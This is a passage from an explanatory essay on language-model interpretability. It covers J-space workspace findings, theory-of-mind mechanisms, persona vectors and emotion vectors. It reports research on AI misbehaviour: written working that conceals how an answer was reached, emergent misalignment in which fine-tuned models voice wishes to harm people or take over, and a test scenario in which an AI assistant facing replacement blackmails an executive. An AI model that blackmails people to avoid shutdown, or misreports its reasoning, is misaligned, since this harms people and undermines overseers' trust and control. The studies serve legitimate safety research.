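where h is the residual stream. The fraction measures how much a tiny change at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at that position or a later one, t′. Averaging over positions in a thousand texts leaves the effect that the change tends to have in general. From this, the researchers derived a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary, which represents a disposition to produce that token now or later. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. Typically about 25 of the directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

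Researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of 50 two-step questions. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "spider" was not just a hidden representation of the answer 8.

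Most of what the model represents about a spider lies outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the part inside had a greater effect on the model's answers. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied it, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the swap from altering the J-space further on.

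The lens also showed that, given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and patching confirmed the order. A person would get the same results in the same order. If the model does each addition with dials or heuristics, as the smaller models do, it follows the same steps as a person but carries out each one by a non-human method.

Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The number of characters did not appear in the J-space when the model was deciding where to break a line, but it did when the model was asked for that number. People also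 use some skills without attending to the details, and can sometimes attend to them when asked.

This result also held more broadly when researchers deleted the ten most active J-space directions at each position. With the strongest deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find an answer in a passage.

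Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the brain's architecture in a transformer. In global workspace theory, the workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through recurrent loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. The theory also predicts that an ambiguous input will suddenly resolve into one interpretation. When they blended the input numbers for two country names, the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but the layers from about a third of the way through the model switched sharply between the two countries. They say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles competition in the brain.

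The lens also has a built-in bias because it describes every state in words from the model's vocabulary. It cannot reveal an intermediate step that has no name, and it misses many concepts that take more than one token to write. In a test of whether one swap could redirect many different questions, 76 of 192 trials succeeded. Results were best for countries and poor for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

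Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's neuronal version, responded to the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Anthropic invited their commentary and several others, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper changed partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's queries, so their commentary is expert scrutiny but not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

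Models may not have copied their workspace from people. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a shared format is useful because a system can write an intermediate result once and many processes can then read it. Brains and transformers may both have developed one for that reason. The finding therefore supports the claim that the two organise information similarly, which is weaker than the claim that they go through the same steps on a given task. The main experiments also used post-trained assistants, not base models.

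### Ciphers and probable sentences

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A person decodes a message by counting back the same number of places for every letter. The method is the same whether the shift is 12 or 13, and whether the message is a sensible sentence or a random string of words.

Both of these differences mattered for GPT-4 in 2023. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. In one example, it correctly decoded a sentence about something that was "not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13 places, but turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.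 A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

A person who miscounts usually gets a wrong letter and a misspelt word. GPT-4 instead produced a fluent sentence about something else, which looks more like a guess at probable text from partial information. Probability also affected its accuracy at reversing a list of words, a task that needs no calculation. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. McCoy and colleagues concluded that we should treat language models as a distinct type of system and not evaluate them as if they were people.

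GPT-4's scores are no guide to how well current reasoning models can decode messages. Developers have since trained these models to write out long working before they answer, rewarding them when the answer is right. A reasoning model can decode a message one letter at a time, with the earlier letters already written down, so a task that GPT-4 often failed becomes a series of small ones. But a high score would not prove that each pass no longer favours probable text, because smaller steps also give that preference less opportunity to cause errors.

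### Written steps and hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 school maths problems and found that deleting J-space directions did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it did not. They suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry. A person using pencil and paper likewise relies less on memory, because the intermediate results are written down.

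A model's written steps can follow a human method even if it computes each token in a non-human way. To add 36 and 59, a model might write that 6 and 9 make 15, that it carries the 1, and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9. If each line depends on the lines before it, the model has done column addition, even if it found 15 with a dial or a lookup table. This is close to Christiano's idea of thinking *via* predicting what a person would write.

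The steps a model writes out can also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. Its internal features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written working led to that answer instead.

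On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 regardless of the suggested answer. So the same model's written working can reflect its computation on one problem and conceal it on another. Reasoning backwards from a hint is also a human method, since pupils do it when they have seen the answer at the back of the book, but it isn't the method the model wrote down.

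A model can therefore describe a human method without using it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying because its training text contains many explanations of it, but its one-word answer to 36 + 59 did not depend on a carried 1. When a model writes its working first, a researcher can test whether it uses the steps by changing one of them. If "carry the 1" were changed to "carry the 2", a model that used the altered step would answer 105. A model that still answered 95 might have corrected the error, or it might never have used the working, and a researcher could tell which only by examining the model's internal numbers.

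## How do language models track what people believe?

To predict Rosa's reply to Dan, a model has to use her belief that he forgot, even if the story has revealed that he was in hospital. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since 1983 with the false-belief test. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind, and Keller and Eisenmann write that children develop it between four and six.

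A language model that tracks only where objects are will fail the Sally-Anne test. But a model trained on psychology books that describe the test can pass it without tracking anyone's beliefs, so researchers have had to write new stories and examine the models' internal workings.

### New stories and altered stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. For the published version of his study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

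Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. In one classic task, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had fooled them. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors came from misunderstanding the physical situation more than from failing to track beliefs. Many disappeared when the text spelled out that the person could see through the bag.

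Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and people a large set of established theory of mind tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. But its training data probably included the established tests, and it scored about ten percentage points below people on a set that other researchers wrote from scratch. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports human-level performance on some tasks but failures on harder benchmarks and simple adversarial changes.

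Newer models have exceeded those scores. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to induce beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not differ significantly from theirs, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 points below them. The small Claude 3.5 Haiku scored at or near zero. The published differences imply that people got only about 55% right, so the tasks were hard for them too.

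On such tests, adults who know an object's location overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know it will look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave GPT-5 a task on which adults had shown this bias in 2007. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look where they believed the object was, and about 0% that they would look in its true location. It therefore reasoned better than people, whereas a perfect predictor of people's answers would have reproduced their bias. But GPT-5 is post-trained, so the result doesn't show what next-token prediction alone would favour.

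Models can still use shortcuts to score well on more complicated questions, such as where Rosa thinks Dan thinks her umbrella is. If the right answer is also the umbrella's actual location, a model can give it without tracking what either person believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) calls a question about such a chain of beliefs shortcut-solvable if the right answer is also the object's actual state, the belief of the first or last person in the chain, or the answer to a shorter chain. Only the remaining questions require the model to follow the whole chain.

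A question also specifies whose belief matters, whereas a story usually doesn't. In *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted and labelled the beliefs in 21 stories. Its labels were about 93% accurate, but its extraction score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added beliefs, was only about 65%. Letting it reason first improved neither figure. A model predicting Rosa's text gets no question about her beliefs, so it has to pick out the relevant belief itself.

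### What next-token prediction teaches by itself

The best evidence from base models comes from Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 open models, some post-trained and some not, on 192 short passages. In each passage, a character puts an object in one place and somebody else moves it, either in front of the character or while they are away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". For each model, they calculated

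log odds = log p(first place) − log p(new place)

which should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The top accuracy was 74.5%, and the best performers included both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. So next-token prediction can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows without any later training. The average model scored only 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for 613 human participants. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

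Trott and colleagues also found that people named the first place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. A likely reason is that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or wrong. The models had the same bias, and the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of theirs. But what John saw affected people's answers more than any model's. The models had apparently learned a habit of wording as thoroughly as people had, but only part of how knowledge affects belief. The sample left out the largest commercial models, so the gap may reflect the models' size more than a limit on what models can learn from text.

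### Noor's milk pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small post-trained model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. The researchers followed the story with a statement about the pitcher, which could be true in fact, true according to Noor, both or neither:

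| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | True in fact, true for Noor | True in fact, false for Noor |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | False in fact, false for Noor | False in fact, true for Noor |

They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Many heads encoded what was actually true. For Noor's belief, probes of most heads did no better than chance, but probes of one group in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

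A probe can pick up vocabulary instead of meaning, but no single phrase could explain this result. The words "does not see" occur in both cells of the right-hand column, but the statement is true for Noor in only one of them. Each statement is also true for her in only one column. Getting the label right therefore requires combining what Noor saw with what the statement claims. A linear probe cannot do this if it gets only a separate signal for each, so the model had probably combined them already. However, the model might have combined them using a rule about words, such as choosing the milk that the story mentions first whenever "does not see" appears.

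Zhu and colleagues then steered the model. They took the output x of the heads with the most accurate probes and replaced it with

x + ασθ

where θ is a direction that a probe had found, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and α sets the strength. They tried several directions and asked the model what the characters in new stories believed:

| Change to Mistral-7B | True-belief stories correct | False-belief stories correct | Both versions correct |
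|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing along the last direction doubled the model's score on false beliefs, while a random push of the same kind did nothing, so the model's answers depend on something along that direction. But pushing along the direction that represented only the character's belief had no useful effect, which makes it doubtful that the researchers had isolated a variable for that belief.

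The successful direction could have improved results partly by making the model favour whichever answer differs from reality. That would help with false beliefs and harm true ones, as happened here. It would not by itself raise the share of stories in which the model got both versions right, because the model has to distinguish the two versions to do that. In Mistral, this share rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it rose only from 37% to 38%, even though accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%. The evidence that steering improved belief tracking is therefore good for Mistral and weak for DeepSeek-7B.

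The direction from the belief task also helped somewhat on other tasks. When the question was what the character would do next, the direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, the direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

Older models were weak at predicting actions from beliefs. On false-belief stories in the same benchmark, GPT-3.5 named the character's belief correctly 69% of the time but predicted the character's action correctly only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. By the standard used here, tracking a mental state means using it to predict, so the 69% alone would have overstated what GPT-3.5 could do.

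### Labels, addresses and pointers

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model gets from a story to an answer. They wrote a set of simple stories, CausalToM, in which they could change one element at a time. In a typical one, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. The prompt specifies that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container.

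Most of the models tested were unreliable on these stories, especially the small ones. The researchers chose three post-trained models that got more than 80% right: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

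1. It gives every character, object and drink a label for its place in the order. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the label "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. They serve as an address, and the label "second drink" is stored beside them.
3. When the question comes, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup travel to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention finds the word whose address matches the pointer and brings back the label "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
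4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer too. Attention finds the word with that label and brings back the word itself, "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. The weight that a token at position t gives to an earlier one at position s is proportional to

exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d)

where the model calculates q(t) from the residual stream at t and k(s) from the stream at s, and d is the number of dimensions in each. If q(t) contains a pointer and k(s) the matching address, their product is large and attention copies information from s to t.

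In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the steps happen in order. The labels appear at the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34 and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. The last token holds the label of the right drink in layers 34 to 52 and the drink itself after layer 56.

### Getting "beer" from a story without beer

The most convincing test of this account uses a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers ran the model on this story, copied the residual stream at the last token, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the stream contained the drink by that layer.

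When the researchers copied the stream from the second story into the original between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the wrong answer to both questions. This fits the account's prediction, because the right drink comes first in the second story. The copied stream therefore contains the label "first drink", and in the original story that label leads to the beer. The second story never mentions beer, so an association between words could not have carried "beer" over from it.

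Two more tests located the other parts. In the first, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the original story, which changed each drink's label but not its word. They patched the stream at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story into the original. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model name the wrong drink when asked about Carla's cup. In the second test, they swapped the labels at the characters and objects. When they let the model recompute everything that followed, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When they held the stream at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

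Suppose the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. Bob is the first character and the cup is the second object, but neither drink has that pair of labels as its address, so the right answer is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee". The model handles this with a third lookup, the *visibility lookback*. At the sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla, it creates a label for that relation, and tokens in the question later use a copy of the label to fetch information from the sentence.

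To find the lookup, Prakash and colleagues copied the stream from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. Replacing the stream only at the sentence about observing made the model answer "coffee" in layers 10 to 23. Replacing it only at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to replace both, as expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. The researchers speculate that the lookup fetches Carla's label, which would let the model treat Bob as knowing what Carla knows.

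The other two models use the same mechanism. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could still answer when no character could observe another, but none was reliable when some could.

### Is this about beliefs at all?

The interventions address the concern that probes may only detect vocabulary, because changing the labels changes the model's answers in the ways the account predicted. But they don't show that the labels are about minds, since the binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", which involves no belief. Earlier studies found similar labels in tasks that only require tracking objects. Only the visibility lookback concerns who knows what.

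CausalToM also contains no false beliefs. Unlike Sally, who is mistaken, a character who sees nothing is only ignorant, so the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues therefore ran some of their tests on Llama-3-70B with stories like Noor's. When they swapped the information about whether a character had seen the change, the model's answer switched between the old state and the new one, in roughly the same layers as before. This comes closest to showing that the mechanism handles false beliefs, but they describe the result as preliminary. The labels also occupied different directions in the residual stream in the two sets of stories. The model seems to reuse a scheme, but researchers have not found a single variable for belief that works everywhere.

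The study used post-trained models, so later training may have contributed to the mechanism. In its behavioural tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of questions correctly when the characters could not see each other, compared with 96% for the post-trained version. When the story mentioned who could observe whom, the base model scored 43% and the post-trained model 91%. Prediction alone may have taught this model to bind facts to characters much better than to follow who sees what. Alternatively, the base model may have had more trouble with the long instructions.

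*Mechanist* (2026) connects beliefs to pretraining more directly. It describes an AI research system that found "belief heads" in Pythia, a family of base models with saved copies from throughout training. As a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to distinguish what is true from what somebody believes, the effect of blocking these heads on that ability changed correspondingly. The system also found such heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo. People in the texts it used stated their beliefs outright, which makes the task easier than inferring what Sally believes from her absence. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that models use one slot for both belief and reality, and separate the two by how they route information over it. This would fit the lookback account, in which a model stores each drink once and the question determines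 which drink it retrieves.

### A part of a mind model

The lookback mechanism is compact in two ways. The labels occupy what Prakash and colleagues call low-rank subspaces, which are a small part of the residual stream. The mechanism also avoids storing beliefs one by one. A novel with ten characters and fifty facts has 500 possible character-fact pairs. A model can instead store the fifty facts with their labels, record who saw what, and compute a particular belief when the text requires it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours lookbacks because a model processes a story without information about what it will have to predict later. Shai and colleagues allowed for this kind of mechanism when they noted that a transformer can look back and recompute what it needs.

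This procedure tracks mental states in a limited sense. The model keeps an internal record of what each character has had the chance to learn, and its answers depend on that record. If the procedure gave the right answers only on a narrow set of stories, it would be fair to call it a substitute for a model of minds. The failures on stories with three characters suggest that it is partly limited in this way, but the same procedure appears in two quite different sets of stories and in models from two developers.

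Lookbacks are better described as part of a mind model, because many beliefs do not come from watching an event. Rosa wrongly infers from Dan's two earlier lapses that he forgot, so the story contains no act of forgetting for the model to look up. To predict her reply, a model has to reproduce that inference or have learned from other texts that people make it. Beliefs that come from lies, wishful thinking or bad memory raise the same difficulty. Lookbacks might store such a belief once the model has worked it out, but they do not explain how it does so.

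No one knows whether people do something similar. Trott and colleagues suggest that passing the test may require a situation model, which is a reader's running representation of who and what is in a scene and what each person believes. Labels that tie Carla to her cup and her coffee would be one way to build a situation model, and a human brain also has to keep facts about Carla separate from facts about Bob. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding from brain recordings that single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex encode information about other people's beliefs. This shows that brains represent beliefs, but it doesn't show whether they use pointers to retrieve them.

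Mistakes might help to tell the methods apart. People under the curse of knowledge tend to answer with what is true rather than what the character believes. The lookback mechanism is prone to a different error. If its labels get mixed up, the model names the other character's drink, as it did when the interventions mixed them up on purpose. Researchers could give people and models the same long stories, with many characters and no patching, and count how often each wrongly gives the true state and how often each gives the state that belongs to another character. Mistral-7B without steering was right on only a third of false-belief stories, which is below chance, so it mostly erred towards the truth, like an extreme case of the human bias. GPT-5 showed no such bias, and people fall somewhere between the two models.

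## Are the characters that models play built on human psychology?

Noor and Carla are characters in stories that a model reads, but an AI assistant may also be a character, whose lines the model writes. When somebody uses a chatbot, the model receives a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant and predicts what the assistant will write next. Marks and colleagues build on this in their persona selection model. They propose that next-token prediction teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, because its training text is full of real people, fictional heroes and villains, and robots. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, someone who chats with Claude is mainly dealing with the Assistant, whose personality explains most of what Claude does.

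Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) answered the objection that a model cannot learn about people's goals because it sees only their text and not their states of mind. He argued that a model can infer the beliefs, aims and other properties of the likely writer of the text so far, and that these inferences then shape what it writes next. The persona selection model applies this to the Assistant, who exists only in the transcript.

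Marks and colleagues separate the character from the network that produces it, as Yudkowsky does with his actress. They think it makes sense to discuss what the Assistant wants, as one might discuss what Hamlet wants, even if the network itself wants nothing. Their theory is therefore mostly about tracking mental states, with the Assistant as one more person to track. It leaves open whether the network uses human methods to work out what the Assistant will do next.

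Some of the evidence is odd behaviour. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a cliché of stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues doubt that post-training rewarded any of these behaviours. A model's text alone can't answer the question, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments on training and on models' internals.

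### Why would training reuse a character?

An AI system can pursue goals without imitating anybody. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Networks trained this way from random weights, with no human games to copy, have become superhuman at chess and Go. An assistant could in principle acquire its goals from post-training in the same way.

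Marks and colleagues think post-training usually reuses a character the model can already write, because this is simpler than building a new one. By the end of pre-training (the next-token stage), a model can write as people with all kinds of goals in all kinds of circumstances, so post-training only has to set the goals and traits of one of them. This ability suits the task, since nearly all post-training consists of conversations in which the model should answer as a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person would. Marks and colleagues also think gradient descent, like evolution, tends to adapt what already exists. Evolution, for example, made the forelimbs of different vertebrates by modifying one ancestral set of bones.

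Simplicity here means how few bits a mechanism adds to an existing model. Nobody has measured those bits for either route, so the argument is a plausible guess about which route gradient descent is more likely to take. It also assumes that a base model has working machinery for pursuing goals, rather than just knowledge of how people with goals tend to write.

If post-training reuses characters, we should be able to trace much of an assistant's behaviour to its base model. According to *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the theory implies that the base model can explain "a lot" of the behaviour, or all of it in the theory's strong form.

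### Insecure code and comic villains

In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was most pronounced in GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational.

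Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training data. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is a careful programmer, who leaves a hole in 1% of programs, and gives a 1% chance to a saboteur, who leaves one in 90%. After one insecure program, Bayes' rule gives

probability of saboteur = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.48

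and after two it is 0.99. A saboteur would also do harm in other ways, so the model's answers change on every subject. If the user asked for insecure code, however, supplying it reveals nothing sinister. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act and not to bully.

With these invented figures, Bayes' rule favours the saboteur in the long run only if more than about a third of the programs are insecure, because a saboteur seldom writes secure ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of bad examples was not enough to cause misalignment. When they mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. These results are compatible with the theory but don't establish it, because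 gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly and other explanations would also allow for a threshold.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produces the effect, not just training on code. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from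 morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed the misaligned models' misbehaviour. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm.

After training on just 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, which suggests that the earlier training had activated a character more than it had built one. Wang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning suggest the same. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned, and some versions mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked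 for the source of such persona features. In four open models, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that models reuse characters from their training text, but there are reasons to doubt that a single villainous character takes over. Each badly trained model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any one feature. Wang and colleagues also trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, so it was better suited to finding concepts the model already had than any that the later training might have created.

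The villain is also not a very faithful model of a person. Real programmers who leave security holes are presumably careless or rushed far more often than murderous, so a model that had inferred the most likely human explanation would have become sloppy. GPT-4o's shift from writing insecure code to talking about world domination owes more to fiction than to the psychology of programmers.

### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

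Chen and colleagues developed a more general tool in 2025, which they call persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary words and compares the residual stream h in responses that do and do not show it:

v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Researchers can then steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up. Instructions, examples and further training could all shift a model along the same vector. The vector for evil could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on ordinary text about those subjects.

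*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested whether persona vectors come from next-token prediction. The vectors formed early in pre-training, and those taken from the base model still steered the finished assistant. Post-training mostly strengthened or weakened traits, and most of the weakening happened at the stage that uses pairs of better and worse responses.

The Assistant also seems to correspond to a direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from *lawyer* and *teenager* to *ghost* and *hive*. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the responses in which the model stayed in the role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters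 such as *bard* or *leviathan* at one end and *reviewer*, *analyst* or *consultant* at the other. The models' normal Assistant was almost at the consultant end.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the average for the normal Assistant and that for all the roles. Moving a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it lose its identity. When Qwen 3 was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. After being pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

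Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates post-training by taking it from finished models and applying it to base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Pushing the base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and mention a religious purpose less often. The base models therefore already had a direction for helpful people, and post-training apparently added the association with being an AI. In a second test, the base version of Gemma 2 processed the finished version's role-play responses, and the main directions in the two versions were nearly identical. This test is weaker because a post-trained model wrote the responses.

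Ordinary conversation can also shift a model along the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question, though the role mattered too. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far away, and *demon* gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues could limit the drift with a rule that acts only when the stream h falls below a threshold τ on the axis v:

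h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Applying this to several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

The character strongly affects how a model behaves, but the directions that distinguish roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the stream during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the response.

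### Desperation and blackmail

Rosa's anger was our earlier example of a variable that a faithful model would need. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such variables in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. In each story, a character feels the emotion, but the text never uses the word or a direct synonym. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the residual stream over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

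The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the message was just as cheerful. The vectors differed mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, the same two dimensions that psychologists find in people's ratings of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues give this resemblance little weight because they expect far simpler language software to show it too.

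They then tested whether the vectors affect what Claude does. In a fictional company, an AI email assistant discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without any intervention, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding or subtracting a vector, at a strength of 5% of the stream's typical size, changed this rate:

| Vector | Blackmail when subtracted | Blackmail when added |
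|---|---:|---:|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

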